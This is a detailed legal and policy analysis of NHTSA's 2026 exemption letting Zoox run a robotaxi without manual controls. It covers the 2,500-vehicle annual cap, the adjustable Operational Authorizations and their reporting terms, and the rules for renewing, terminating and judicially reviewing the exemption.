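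NHTSA's descriptions suggest that the limit applies to fixed years, but they don't rule out a rolling count. Its announcement refers to up to 2,500 vehicles "annually", and its notice of Zoox's request refers to "each" 12-month period covered by the exemption. In the rule on vehicles built in stages, the agency instead wrote "any 12 consecutive month period", which is much closer to a rolling count.

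A rolling limit would mostly affect when Zoox could deploy vehicles. In the table's second example, Zoox could deploy only 2,100 more vehicles before June 2028. It could then add the remaining 400 in June and July, as the vehicles from the previous summer dropped out of the 12-month window. The two-year total would still be 2,900.

Zoox has good reason to count carefully, because vehicles beyond the limit would not be exempt from the general ban. If it applies to renew the exemption, it will also have to tell NHTSA how many exempted vehicles it has sold.

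### Cars built before the exemption

Zoox had 105 robotaxis on public roads when it received the exemption. None of them could have qualified under the regulation as it stood earlier that month, because section 555.7(f) limited an exemption to "vehicles manufactured on and after the effective date".

That policy dates from October 1974, when NHTSA said that exemptions should not be retroactive. The agency worried that a retroactive exemption could excuse a manufacturer that had already broken the law by building noncomplying vehicles.

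The restriction also affected manufacturers that had done nothing wrong. Timothy Goodman, the lawyer who wrote to Carlson, had a client that was legally testing automated vehicles on public roads under the exception Congress created in 2015. The client planned to seek a general exemption for identical vehicles, and Goodman asked whether that exemption could also cover the test vehicles.

Carlson agreed that this would be logical. The test vehicles had never violated the Safety Act, so the reason for the 1974 policy did not apply to them. Congress had required companies using the testing exception to agree not to sell the vehicles afterwards, but Carlson did not think Congress meant to keep a vehicle off the market once NHTSA had found an identical one safe enough. But she thought the regulation was too clear to interpret any other way. The agency would have to amend it, and she wrote that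 it could best do so after giving the public notice and a chance to comment.

NHTSA amended the regulation on 31 July 2026 through an interim final rule, without taking comments first. The rule removed the restriction on when a vehicle was built. NHTSA described the change as bringing the regulation into line with the Administrator's "statutory discretion" to decide which vehicles an exemption covers. This reading of the law is sound, because section 30113 allows NHTSA to exempt "motor vehicles" without distinguishing between old and new ones. The agency had created the restriction itself and could remove it.

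The procedure is easier to criticize. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to invite comments before it changes a regulation, although there are exceptions, such as when it has good cause not to wait. NHTSA seems to have hurried because Zoox's demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August. If NHTSA had left the old restriction in place, Zoox would have had permission to run a taxi business but no eligible taxis, and its existing cars would have had to leave public roads within weeks unless the agency extended the demonstration exemption. But NHTSA had known about the problem since at least 2022 and had been considering Zoox's application for eleven months, so it had time to invite comments.

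The public could comment afterwards, originally until 31 August. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 30 September at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group. The agency plans to respond to the comments in a final rule, which may change the interim one. The interim rule applies in the meantime.

NHTSA decides which vehicles each exemption covers, so older vehicles do not become exempt automatically. Under its new guidance, exemptions still "generally" apply to vehicles built on or after the effective date. Axios reports that Zoox's exemption clears the way for the company to convert its demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles to paid service.

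Zoox's cars are a harder case than those of Goodman's client. Zoox did not qualify for the 2015 testing exception, and it built many of the cars relying on a certification that NHTSA disputed but never ruled on. If that certification was invalid, the 1974 policy was meant to exclude vehicles like these. Still, an exemption that starts on 31 July 2026 does not have to excuse anything Zoox did earlier. Excluding the cars would have forced the company to replace them with identical new ones, at considerable cost and with no benefit to safety.

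NHTSA's guidance is unclear about whether Zoox's 105 demonstration cars count toward the limit of 2,500. The guidance refers to vehicles "manufactured for commercial use" within a 12-month period. The demonstration cars might never count under that wording, because Zoox built them earlier and NHTSA's August 2025 letter barred it from selling them or charging fares.

The better view is that each car counts when it enters paid service. Congress limited sales, so a car that sits on a dealer's lot for a year counts when somebody buys it. NHTSA treats commercial deployment as equivalent to a sale, so a converted robotaxi should count when it is deployed commercially. Otherwise, now that older vehicles are eligible, a company could stockpile cars before it applied and deploy them all on top of the 2,500. Under this view, if Zoox converts all 105, it would have 2,395 places left for the first 12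 months. The question makes little difference to Zoox, because 105 is only about 4 percent of one year's allowance, but it could matter a great deal to a manufacturer with a bigger stock.

### Zoox's factory and its competitors

The limit is unlikely to hold Zoox back soon. To reach it in the first year, the company would have to deploy almost 24 times as many vehicles as it had on the road in July 2026.

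In August 2025 Transport Topics reported that Zoox's California factory was eventually supposed to build 10,000 robotaxis a year. At that rate the factory would reach the annual limit in three months, and Zoox could not use the other 7,500 vehicles commercially in the United States without another change in the law. The limit may therefore affect investment before it affects service, because a company has to pay for machinery and hire workers well before it builds cars at that rate.

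The limit doesn't apply to Waymo's converted cars, because they meet the standards and a manufacturer can build any number of compliant cars. If Waymo switched to a car without a brake pedal under the present rules, the car's manufacturer would need an exemption and could deploy only 2,500 a year, even if the software stayed the same.

This makes the limit a poor way to control the risks of automated driving. Waymo could add 10,000 cars in a year even if its software were worse than Zoox's. The limit is better suited to risks from the waived equipment, such as the windshield glass, because it restricts how many people ride in vehicles with an unproven substitute.

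Tesla hopes to avoid the limit with its Cybercab, which looks much more like Zoox's vehicle. It has not asked for an exemption. According to Axios, Tesla is betting that it doesn't need one because the Trump administration is getting rid of the rules that would require it. Tesla builds more than a million cars a year, so an exemption for 2,500 Cybercabs a year would be of little use to it except as a trial.

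Tesla's approach depends on when the rules change. On 26 June, NHTSA announced a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for driverless cars, according to the law firm Covington (2026), and it accepted comments until 27 July. A proposal does not change the law, however. For mirrors, NHTSA had said only that it intended to update the standard when it granted Zoox's exemption. If Tesla certified a car without a brake pedal or mirrors before those rules changed, it would take much the same risk that Zoox took in 2022. After the changes, it could certify the car in the ordinary way and build as many as it wanted.

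The same changes could free Zoox from the limit, but NHTSA's planned updates do not include the glass standard, No. 205. If those updates are made, fitting a compliant windshield might help the company more than any increase in the cap.

### Attempts to change the limit in Congress

In 2017, the House of Representatives voted to raise the limit. Its SELF DRIVE Act would have allowed each manufacturer up to 25,000 exempted vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the third and fourth years. The Senate never voted on its own bill, and neither bill became law.

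A new SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in 2026, would have NHTSA write safety regulations specifically for automated vehicles and would let their developers remove manual driving controls, according to Covington. That permission could help Zoox more than a higher limit, because a vehicle that needs no exemption can be built in any number. Zoox would still need an exemption, though, unless the permission also covered mirrors, wipers and glass.

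Covington also describes two other bills that have less to do with the 2,500-vehicle limit. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request. That deadline would not have helped Zoox, which waited 343 days, but it would have helped General Motors. A House committee approved the other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, in late May. It covers automated trucks and other commercial vehicles under a different agency and does not direct NHTSA to create a similar system for cars.

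Efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled by August 2026, according to Baker Donelson. Any of these bills that does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The best argument for a higher limit is that the number 2,500 is unrelated to the vehicle's safety. NHTSA has already found the Zoox at least as safe overall as a compliant car, and any vehicles built beyond the limit would be identical to those within it. A low limit also makes each vehicle more expensive, because the company must spread its design and factory costs over fewer of them. The limit therefore favors converted cars over purpose-built ones, regardless of how well either drives.

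Opponents can reply that exemptions should be rare. The transportation unions already object to "governing by exemption", and a limit of 100,000 would let a manufacturer run an ordinary car business without meeting the standards. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told Axios that there seems to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment. She is concerned about the evidence, and a small fleet limits the harm if NHTSA's finding is wrong.

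A larger fleet would produce evidence faster but put more people at risk in the meantime. If each robotaxi drove 40,000 miles a year, a fleet of 25,000 would cover 250 million miles in three months, while a fleet of 2,500 would take two and a half years. But if the vehicles had twice the national death rate, the larger fleet would be involved in about 24 deaths a year and the smaller one in two or three.

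The 2017 bill tried to deal with this by raising the limit in stages, but the stages followed a fixed schedule, so a manufacturer with a poor record would have received the same increase as one with a good record. Tying each increase to crash rates and miles driven would be safer, and NHTSA could require companies to report both as a condition of the exemption.

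## The conditions: operational authorizations, reporting and limits on use

NHTSA divided the conditions on Zoox's exemption between two documents. The grant notice in the Federal Register contains the permanent terms. An Operational Authorization contains the current rules for running the fleet, and NHTSA can replace it without granting a new exemption.

The legal basis for this arrangement is section 30113, which allows exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate". NHTSA reasons that this wording does not require the terms to stay the same. Before Zoox, the agency rarely attached terms to general exemptions, and when it did, it wrote a single fixed set for the life of the vehicles.

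### How NHTSA issues and changes an authorization

In its summary of the grant, NHTSA calls one of the exemption's permanent terms an "enhanced oversight condition". It requires Zoox's vehicles to follow Operational Authorizations that the agency issues. If Zoox ran a car outside its authorized area, it would therefore violate the exemption as well as the authorization.

The permanent terms also outlast the exemption's two years. Under NHTSA's interim guidance, released with the decision, a vehicle built under an exemption remains subject to the grant notice for the rest of its life. A robotaxi that Zoox builds in June 2028 would still need to follow the current authorization to carry passengers in 2033. Without this rule, NHTSA would lose its special control over the fleet when the fleet was largest.

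NHTSA issues the first authorization on the day it publishes the grant, which for Zoox was 31 July 2026. The agency fits the authorization to what the automated driving system can already do. As far as NHTSA is concerned, the manufacturer can start building and commercially deploying vehicles immediately.

To operate beyond its current terms, Zoox must ask NHTSA for new operating locations, changes to existing terms, or permission to use new capabilities of the vehicle. If Zoox asked to add a city and to drive there in weather that its current terms rule out, NHTSA could allow both, allow the city but not the weather, or refuse both. It would put any new permission into a modified authorization. The guidance doesn't set a deadline for the agency's answer, specify the evidence a request must contain, or provide for public comment.

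NHTSA can also tighten the terms without a request. According to Baker Donelson, it may modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. Carrier Management reports that the agency will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave. If the cars repeatedly blocked one intersection, NHTSA could bar them from that area without restricting the rest of the service. It could also suspend the authorization, which would take the cars off the road without ending the exemption.

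The agency posts each authorization in the public docket when it is issued. Zoox's docket, which also contains its application, is NHTSA-2025-0523 on Regulations.gov. The law firm summaries and press reports from the summer of 2026 describe the original terms. The current terms are in the newest authorization in the docket.

### The terms on Zoox

The table lists the known terms and their sources. Baker Donelson and Carrier Management do not say which of the two documents contains each term. NHTSA's description of the system implies that rules about particular operations, such as weather limits, belong in the authorization.

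| Subject | What Zoox must do | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Operate under the current Operational Authorization | Official document: NHTSA |
| Label | Fix a permanent label to each vehicle naming the standards it is exempt from | Official text: the Safety Act and part 555 |
| Operating area | Publish maps of where the vehicles operate | Press: Carrier Management |
| Weather | Not operate in adverse weather | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
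| Children | Not carry children under eight unaccompanied | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
| Remote staff | Have trained remote assistants available at all times | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
| Location of remote staff | Keep all of them in the United States | Press: Carrier Management |
| Incidents | Report within set periods, with crash data, video and police reports | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
| Stops | Report inappropriate stops on roads | Press: Carrier Management |
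| Monthly reports | Report ADS disengagements, lane departures and citations for moving violations | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
| New versions | Tell NHTSA about milestone releases of software and hardware | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
| Emergency stop | Be able to stop the whole fleet operating if NHTSA orders it | Law firm: Baker Donelson |
| Sale | Not sell any of the vehicles to the public | Press: Carrier Management |

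### Places, weather and passengers

Residents and city officials can use the map to see where to expect the vehicles. The map also makes the area limit easier to enforce, because anyone who sees a Zoox outside the published area can report it. Without the map, NHTSA would depend mostly on the company's own records.

The effect of the weather rule depends on what counts as "adverse", which Baker Donelson's summary doesn't define. The 2025 demonstration letter ruled out operating in heavy rain and fog. A ban limited to heavy rain would interrupt a taxi service occasionally, but a ban covering any rain would make it unreliable in a city such as Seattle. Zoox will probably ask NHTSA to relax this sort of term first if it wants to expand beyond dry places.

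Things other than weather can also impair the sensors. When a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas in June 2026, the problem was smoke, which a rule about weather might not cover. A term requiring the car to stop whenever it could not see well enough would address the hazard more directly, but it would be harder for NHTSA to check, because only the ADS could measure how well the car could see.

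The age limit makes up for the lack of a driver, who could refuse a young child who is alone, fasten the child's seat belt, or call for help if the child panics. Zoox's staff can help only through a screen and a speaker, and only after somebody notices the child. The rule will work only if the company checks who gets in, since a parent can order the ride on an adult's account. Eight is a low age for riding alone, and a state or Zoox could set a higher one.

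### Remote staff

Remote assistance matters more for a Zoox than for a robotaxi converted from an ordinary car. If a Waymo gets stuck, an employee or a police officer may be able to get in and drive it away, but nobody can do that in a Zoox because it has no steering wheel.

The rule that assistants must be available at all times doesn't by itself set how many there must be. One assistant for 20 cars and one for 500 would both meet it, but when something goes wrong with many cars at once, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, passengers in the larger fleet will wait much longer. A maximum number of vehicles per assistant, written into the authorization, would be more useful than the availability rule alone.

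Requiring the staff to work in the United States makes it easier for NHTSA to inspect the center and question them, and usually shortens the distance the signal has to travel. The staff are also more likely to know American road signs and emergency vehicles. But working in the United States does not make up for poor training or a workload that leaves assistants tired.

Carrier Management calls these people "remote operators" and Baker Donelson calls them "remote assistants". The first term could also include people who drive the car remotely. If the location rule covers both groups, Zoox can't avoid it by changing a job title.

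### Sale, labels and the order to stop

The ban on selling vehicles to the public makes it practical for NHTSA to adjust the exemption's terms. NHTSA can change the rules for a fleet quickly when one company controls the software and decides where every car goes. This would be much harder with 2,500 private owners, some of whom would miss or ignore the notice. The ban is a small burden on Zoox because the company already planned to keep the cars.

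Under the general law on exemptions, section 30113(h) of Title 49, an exempted vehicle must carry a permanent label that names or describes each standard it is exempt from. Section 555.9 of the regulation provides the wording, which certifies that the vehicle meets all applicable standards except the ones listed and gives the exemption number. The manufacturer must also put a notice on the windshield or a side window.

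The new label restores the certification that NHTSA made Zoox remove or cover in 2025, except where the exemption applies. Zoox can't use the exemption to excuse a weak seat belt anchor, for example, because it has certified that part in the ordinary way.

Baker Donelson's term for the emergency-stop requirement, "kill switch", could mislead, because an order to cease operating doesn't necessarily mean that every car would stop immediately. Hundreds of cars stopping in traffic lanes would block ambulances and endanger passengers, so a sensible procedure would have each car finish or shorten its trip and park. But if the driving itself were dangerous, even driving to a parking place would carry some risk, so NHTSA and Zoox need to agree in advance which kind of stop suits which emergency.

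### What every operator must report

Zoox's reporting duties are in addition to those under Standing General Order 2021-01, which also covers its competitors. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021. It requires the companies NHTSA names to report crashes involving an ADS, and some involving driver-assistance systems, within a set time after learning of them. Before the order, NHTSA learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to report them.

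Baker Donelson says the crash-reporting duty in the BUILD 250 Act, the draft bill on automated commercial vehicles, aligns with the order. The bill would require reports of at least those crashes that kill or seriously injure somebody, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an air bag or leave a vehicle needing a tow.

NHTSA narrowed the order in April 2025, with effect from the reporting period that began on 16 June. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash, and a company no longer has to file a report for a month in which it had no crashes. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that it had seldom followed up. Companies must still report most of the crashes that they had to report before.

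Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. The agency says its contacts with companies under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These totals can't show how many problems the order missed.

| | Standing General Order | Additional terms for Zoox |
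|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that NHTSA names | Zoox, for its exempted vehicles |
| Crashes | Those that meet the order's criteria | Crash data, video and police reports within set periods |
| Events without a crash | None | Inappropriate stops, lane departures, disengagements and traffic citations |
| Regular reports | None for a month without reportable crashes | Monthly reports on operations |
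| Changes to the vehicle | None | Notice of milestone software and hardware releases |
| Public access | NHTSA publishes the crash reports on its website | NHTSA publishes the authorizations; Zoox may ask it to keep commercial information confidential |

### What the additional reports can show

The biggest addition is information about mistakes that do not end in a crash. These mistakes happen far more often than crashes, so NHTSA can spot a pattern in them much sooner. They also include some of the behavior that worries city governments most.

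If a driverless car stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anything, there is no crash to report under the general order. On 8 July 2026, three weeks before the Zoox decision, Morrison wrote an open letter to ADS developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. According to Sidley, Morrison described a failure to detect and respond properly to such scenes as "a functional insufficiency" and called on companies to put their resources into fixing it immediately. Zoox's duty to report inappropriate stops gives NHTSA a way to check whether its vehicles interfere with first responders.

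Lane departures and disengagements are harder to interpret. A car may cross a lane line because its software has misjudged the road, or because it is passing a parked delivery truck. In a test car with a safety driver, a disengagement usually means a person took over. Nobody in a Zoox can take over, so the car has to stop safely or rely on help from the remote center. Disengagements may therefore be rarer in a Zoox but more serious, and NHTSA should not compare them directly with those of ordinary test cars.

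Traffic citations have a different weakness, because they reflect policing as well as driving. A car that runs a red light at three in the morning will probably not get a ticket. Video from the vehicle would be better evidence, but someone has to know there is a reason to look at it.

Notices of new releases help NHTSA trace a change in the robotaxis' behavior to its cause. If lane departures rise in the week after an update, the agency can ask Zoox what it changed and whether it should restore the earlier version.

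These counts, like crash counts, mean little without the distance driven. Baker Donelson does not list miles among the monthly figures, though Zoox owns the fleet and could easily supply them.

Zoox must tell NHTSA more about ordinary driving errors in its small fleet than the general order requires Waymo to report about its much larger one. Zoox has these additional duties because its vehicle lacks a brake pedal and mirrors, but most of the reports are about software, which both companies have. The reports will also be narrow evidence for a national driving standard, since they will come from one company's ADS in one unusual vehicle.

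A general rule would work better. NHTSA is preparing one that would make the crash-reporting order part of its regulations. In June 2026 the United States also voted for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving, whose draft included provisions on monitoring vehicles after deployment. Either could lead to wider reporting, but NHTSA would have to put the duty into US rules before it applied to everyone.

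### The case for adjustable terms

NHTSA argues that fixed terms don't suit a vehicle whose abilities change with its software. A service may begin with slow cars in a small area and later run across a whole region at higher speeds. If the agency wrote permanent rules at the start, it would have to guess what the ADS could do years later. It might then keep an improved car off streets it could handle, or allow a car onto streets it couldn't yet handle.

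Adjustable terms speed up the first decision and also let the agency respond to problems. If the terms were fixed, the agency might have to either tolerate a fault or start proceedings against the whole exemption, which would be a drastic response to a problem that occurs on only a few streets.

The grant came 142 days after comments opened on Zoox's application. If every new city required a full procedure of that length, each request would use up about a fifth of the exemption's two years.

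This reasoning is strong for limits on places, speeds and weather but much weaker for reporting, because a software update is no reason for NHTSA to stop receiving reports of crashes or blocked roads. The agency could require a minimum set of reports in the grant notice, where the requirement would last for the life of the vehicles, and leave only the operating limits adjustable. Otherwise Zoox could ask NHTSA to reduce the reporting requirements through the same process it uses to add a city.

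NHTSA also relies on its experience with special exemptions for research and demonstration, whose terms it already changes by letter. From 2016 through 2025 it issued these exemptions for more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems, in over 360 projects. That experience is useful, but the projects averaged little more than one vehicle each. Under the general exemption, Zoox alone may deploy up to 5,000 vehicles, more than ten times the total for all those projects, and they will carry paying passengers.

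### Changes without public comment

The main weakness of the system is that the public is guaranteed a say only at the beginning. When NHTSA invited comment on Zoox's application in March 2026, it said it might later change the operating terms through public letters. People could comment on this approach then, but they will not necessarily get to comment on each change.

The procedure for changing the exemption itself is stricter. If someone applies to modify or terminate it, NHTSA publishes a notice of the application and of its response in the Federal Register. For a modified authorization, the guidance provides only for a copy in the docket. Where a term appears therefore affects how NHTSA can change it, as well as how long it lasts. NHTSA can change a speed limit by letter if the limit is in the authorization, but would have to announce the change in the Federal Register if the limit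 were in the grant notice.

Skipping a month of public comment may be fine for small changes, such as adding three streets to a service area. But a series of small changes could turn a low-speed service that runs in a few neighborhoods in dry weather into one that uses highways at night in the rain, without the public ever commenting on the service as a whole.

Lifting a condition could also raise a legal problem. If a ban on driving in bad weather helped justify NHTSA's finding on safety or the public interest, lifting the ban would remove part of the justification. The agency would need evidence that the finding still holds, and a critic could argue that the public should have a chance to examine that evidence. NHTSA's best reply is that Congress left the terms to the agency's judgment, and that the public knew the exemption might change when it commented. A court would probably accept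 this for modest expansions, but it might not for a service very different from the one in the application.

The transportation unions wanted changes to be approved in advance, and NHTSA and Zoox handle that approval between themselves. Other people may petition NHTSA to modify the exemption, but the guidance gives them no formal role in revising an authorization.

NHTSA could improve this process without slowing it much. It could decide minor requests by letter and take public comment for two weeks on major ones, such as a new city or the first use of highways. It could also publish each authorization with its reasons and a summary of what Zoox had reported since the last one. People could then at least see whether good results justified an expansion.

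### Dependence on NHTSA's staff and will

The monthly reports have no effect unless someone at NHTSA reads them. Each exempted company will send the agency more data and more requests to change its terms, and the work will grow with the fleets. Because companies will press for answers to their requests, a short-staffed office could easily spend its time on expansions and fall behind on checking the data for warning signs.

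Morrison says the agency will act. Sidley quotes him promising "an unapologetic exercise of our oversight and enforcement authorities" alongside policies that enable innovation. In PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, he pointed to NHTSA's investigations and recalls after driverless cars passed school buses or got in the way of first responders, and said of unsafe behavior that "we jump on that really quickly". The recalls under the general order partly support his claim.

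But enforcement after an incident differs from refusing a company's request before one. NHTSA wants driverless cars to succeed commercially, and in its summary of the grant it says authorizations "may update and expand" as the technology matures, without mentioning that they may narrow. NHTSA can narrow them, but the terms, at least in the published summaries, set no crash rate or number of blocked roads at which it must. Such automatic limits would protect the public even if a future Administrator were reluctant to act.

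Zoox would also benefit if NHTSA said in advance what record would earn it a larger operating area and what record would lose it one. The company has to decide how many cars to build and which cities to prepare for, but a future Administrator could narrow its permission by letter as quickly as the current one can widen it. With criteria set in advance, Zoox could plan around its own performance and worry less about who runs the agency.

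## How long the exemption lasts and how it can be renewed, changed or withdrawn

Zoox may build cars under the exemption for two years, but that limit does not apply to how long the cars may carry passengers. In its interim guidance, NHTSA calls the two years the "manufacturing period".

### A robotaxi built in June 2028

Suppose Zoox finishes a robotaxi on 15 June 2028 and puts it into paid service on 1 July. The manufacturing period ends on 31 July, but the car keeps its exemption from parts of the eight standards. In 2033 it can still carry paying passengers without a brake pedal, as long as it complies with the grant notice and the Operational Authorization then in force. Zoox could not commercially use an identical car finished on 15 August 2028 unless it had renewed the exemption, applied for renewal in time, or no longer needed an exemption because NHTSA had changed the standards.

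The position is less clear for a car that leaves the factory in June 2028 but makes its first paid trip in September. The guidance suggests that the date of manufacture decides whether a car is exempt, so this one would be. But NHTSA's summary of the grant describes permission both to manufacture the vehicle and to deploy it commercially, and the exemption runs only through 31 July 2028. Zoox can avoid the question by putting every finished car into service before that date.

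Under the 2025 demonstration exemption, by contrast, Zoox would have had to take its cars off public roads soon after the exemption expired. Under that rule, a taxi built in the last month of production would have had only a few weeks to earn back its cost.

Although the U.S. Code allows exemptions only "on a temporary basis", an exemption's expiry does not seem to make cars already built under it illegal. The federal standards are rules for new vehicles, and the ban on selling noncomplying ones generally stops applying once somebody has bought the vehicle to use it. If the expiry also covered existing cars, a person who bought an exempted car could find two years later that it was illegal. This reasoning is a little weaker for Zoox, whose cars are never sold to such a buyer, but NHTSA would presumably answer that it treats commercial deployment like a sale.

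### Renewal and the 60-day rule

NHTSA can renew the exemption only if Zoox applies again. The agency must then publish the application, take comments, and again make its findings on overall safety and the public interest. A renewal can last up to two years. The statute doesn't limit the number of renewals, so Zoox could in principle build exempted cars for decades, at up to 2,500 a year.

NHTSA would have much better evidence for judging a renewal than it had for the original request. In 2026, Zoox had 105 cars and had never charged a fare for a ride in them. By 2028, NHTSA should have many months of reports on a paid service, which could help or hurt Zoox's case. Zoox would also have to say again whether it intends to comply with the standards when the exemption ends. Realistically, its answer would be that it will comply if NHTSA changes the standards.

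Under section 555.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 555—Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, an exemption continues until NHTSA decides on its renewal if the manufacturer applied at least 60 days before the termination date. Zoox's exemption terminates on 31 July 2028, so the company must apply by 1 June 2028 to continue production under the exemption if NHTSA's decision is late.

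Zoox would be wise to apply earlier. The rule protects only an application that meets the content requirements of section 555.5, so if the paperwork had a gap, the company could lose its protection with no time left to fix the problem. The regulation also measures the two-year maximum from the "date of issuance". NHTSA approved the exemption on 29 July 2026, two days before publishing it, so the deadline would be 30 May if the two years were counted from the approval.

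NHTSA took 343 days to decide Zoox's first application. If Zoox applied for renewal on 1 June 2028 and NHTSA took as long, the decision would come on 10 May 2029, and Zoox could keep building cars for 283 days after the original end date. To get a decision by 31 July 2028 at that pace, Zoox would have to apply by 23 August 2027, when it would have at most about a year of paid service to report. The 60-day rule therefore gives Zoox a reason to apply fairly late, since it could show a longer record without losing production. But if NHTSA denied the application, the exemption would end then, and the regulation gives a manufacturer no time to wind down its factory.

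These extra months seem to conflict with the statute, which limits each grant to two years. But the Administrative Procedure Act has a similar rule for federal licenses in general, and its definition of a license includes a statutory exemption, so Zoox could probably rely on that rule. The limit of 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period would presumably still apply during the wait, so Zoox could pass the widely reported total of 5,000 before its exemption was renewed.

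### The grounds for ending the exemption early

NHTSA can terminate or modify the exemption before 2028 if the exemption is no longer consistent with the public interest and the objectives of the Safety Act, or if the agency granted it on the basis of false, fraudulent or misleading information. The second ground could apply even if Zoox had acted in good faith, for example by reporting a stopping distance from a test it didn't know was faulty.

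Any interested person, including a union, a fire department or a competitor, may petition NHTSA to terminate or modify the exemption. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition under part 552, the regulation that also covers requests for new standards and defect investigations. It must publish a notice in the Federal Register even if it acts without a petition, but section 555.8 does not require a public comment period in either case.

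Administrator Jonathan Morrison said NHTSA could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues", according to Carrier Management. The agency does have this power, but major safety issues are not themselves one of the two grounds for withdrawal. NHTSA would have to show that, because of those issues, the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the Act's aim of reducing crashes, deaths and injuries.

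That would be easy if faulty braking software had injured several people and Zoox could not fix it, but harder if Zoox had already fixed the software or if Waymo's cars, which need no exemption, had the same problem. If NHTSA tried to terminate the exemption because of how the cars drive, Zoox could also quote the grant notice, in which the agency disclaimed authority to demand better safety performance from an applicant. NHTSA could reply, probably correctly, that the public-interest ground is broader than the safety comparison, but the disclaimer would still make its case harder.

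The Administrative Procedure Act also gives Zoox some protection. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw a license, it must usually give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, public interest or safety requires it.

Termination is poorly suited to an emergency because section 555.8 does not specify what happens to cars already on the road. If termination works like expiry, Zoox would have to stop building cars but could keep running the ones it had. If termination instead removes the exemption from every car, the whole fleet would lose its legal basis. Suspending the Operational Authorization would give NHTSA a faster and clearer result.

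| | Tightening or suspending the Operational Authorization | Modifying or terminating the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Reason NHTSA needs | None specified; Baker Donelson describes the power as discretionary | One of the two grounds in section 555.8 |
| Who can formally start the process | NHTSA, or Zoox if it wants a change | NHTSA, or any interested person by petition |
| Public notice | A copy of the new authorization in the docket | A notice in the Federal Register |
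| Cars already in service | Must follow the new terms or stop | Depends on what NHTSA orders |
| Production of new cars | May continue | May continue only on the new terms, or must stop |

### Review by a court

Under the Safety Act, people have 59 days to challenge a new safety standard directly in a federal court of appeals. An exemption is not a standard, so a challenge to Zoox's would probably go to a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The general time limit there is six years, which would allow a filing as late as July 2032. Sidley's summary of the grant mentions no lawsuit, but the firm published it only five days after the announcement.

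A judge would consider whether NHTSA followed the required procedure, stayed within the statute and gave a reasonable explanation. Opponents could argue that Congress required a finding of equal "overall safety", and that NHTSA could not properly make that finding while declining to set a level for how well the car must drive. NHTSA would have to persuade the court that its reading of the statute is the better one.

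Opponents could also challenge the interim final rule that made older vehicles eligible, because NHTSA issued it without first inviting comments. If they won on that point alone, the 105 cars built before the exemption might lose their coverage, but cars built after it would not.

Anyone who sues must first show a concrete injury. Zoox could easily do so if NHTSA terminated its exemption, and a rival that had paid to build compliant cars might also be able to. A resident worried about a possible crash or a union worried about future jobs would have more trouble. If NHTSA refused a petition to terminate the exemption, the petitioner could try to sue over the refusal, but courts generally give agencies a lot of freedom to decide not to act.

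### Changing the standards instead

Zoox would not need an exemption if the standards no longer conflicted with its vehicle. NHTSA proposed changes to five standards between March and June 2026, all for vehicles that have an automated driving system (ADS) and no manual driving controls. All five were still proposals on 31 July, when NHTSA described them in its notice on the automated-vehicle framework.

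The agency published the first two proposals on 16 March. One would drop the requirement in Standard No. 102 to display the gear position. The other would exempt these vehicles from Nos. 103 and 104, on windshield defrosting and wiping. On 1 April it proposed a change to No. 110, which requires a tire information placard on the driver's side. If a vehicle has no driver's side, the placard would go on the left.

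Zoox's exemption does not cover Standard No. 102 or No. 110, so neither change would shorten the list of standards it does cover. The placard proposal also shows how hard it is to remove every assumption about a driver. It refers to a vehicle's left side, but a Zoox has no fixed left side because it can travel with either end first.

The proposal on No. 135, published on 26 June, matters more to Zoox because it deals with the brake pedal. It would also revise the definitions, warning lights, performance requirements and test procedures for vehicles without manual controls. The revised procedures could specify, for example, when a stopping test begins if nobody presses a pedal.

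A final rule might not help immediately. The Safety Act generally requires at least 180 days between when a standard is issued and when it takes effect, unless NHTSA finds good cause for a different date. NHTSA's occupant-protection rule, issued in March 2022, took effect that September. If NHTSA issued the brake rule in December 2026, the rule would ordinarily take effect around June 2027, before the second year of Zoox's exemption began.

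The table sets these proposals, and the further changes that NHTSA announced in its press release on the grant, against Zoox's eight exemptions.

| Standard | NHTSA's position on 31 July 2026 | If NHTSA completes the change |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting | Proposed | Exemption unnecessary |
| No. 104, wiping | Proposed | Exemption unnecessary |
| No. 135, brakes | Proposed | Exemption probably unnecessary, depending on the final text |
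| No. 108, lamps | Intends to update | Depends on the text |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Intends to update | Depends on the text |
| No. 201, interior impact | Intends to update, for sun visors | Exemption probably unnecessary |
| No. 208, crash protection | Intends to update, for warning labels | Exemption probably unnecessary |
| No. 205, glazing | Not among the announced updates for automated vehicles | Exemption probably still necessary |

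If NHTSA completed only the existing proposals, Zoox would still need an exemption from parts of five standards. If NHTSA also completed the planned updates, and they fit Zoox's vehicle, Zoox would need an exemption only for the glass.

Sidley's account of the glass standard, No. 205, is slightly more encouraging. The firm says NHTSA's published regulatory agenda includes revisions to all eight standards, seven of them in rulemakings specifically about vehicles with an ADS. The eighth is almost certainly No. 205, because the press release names the other seven in that context. But a general revision of No. 205 might not help a vehicle with Zoox's windows. In that case, every new Zoox would remain subject to the 2,500-vehicle limit because of its glass alone, and the company would have to renew the exemption every two years.

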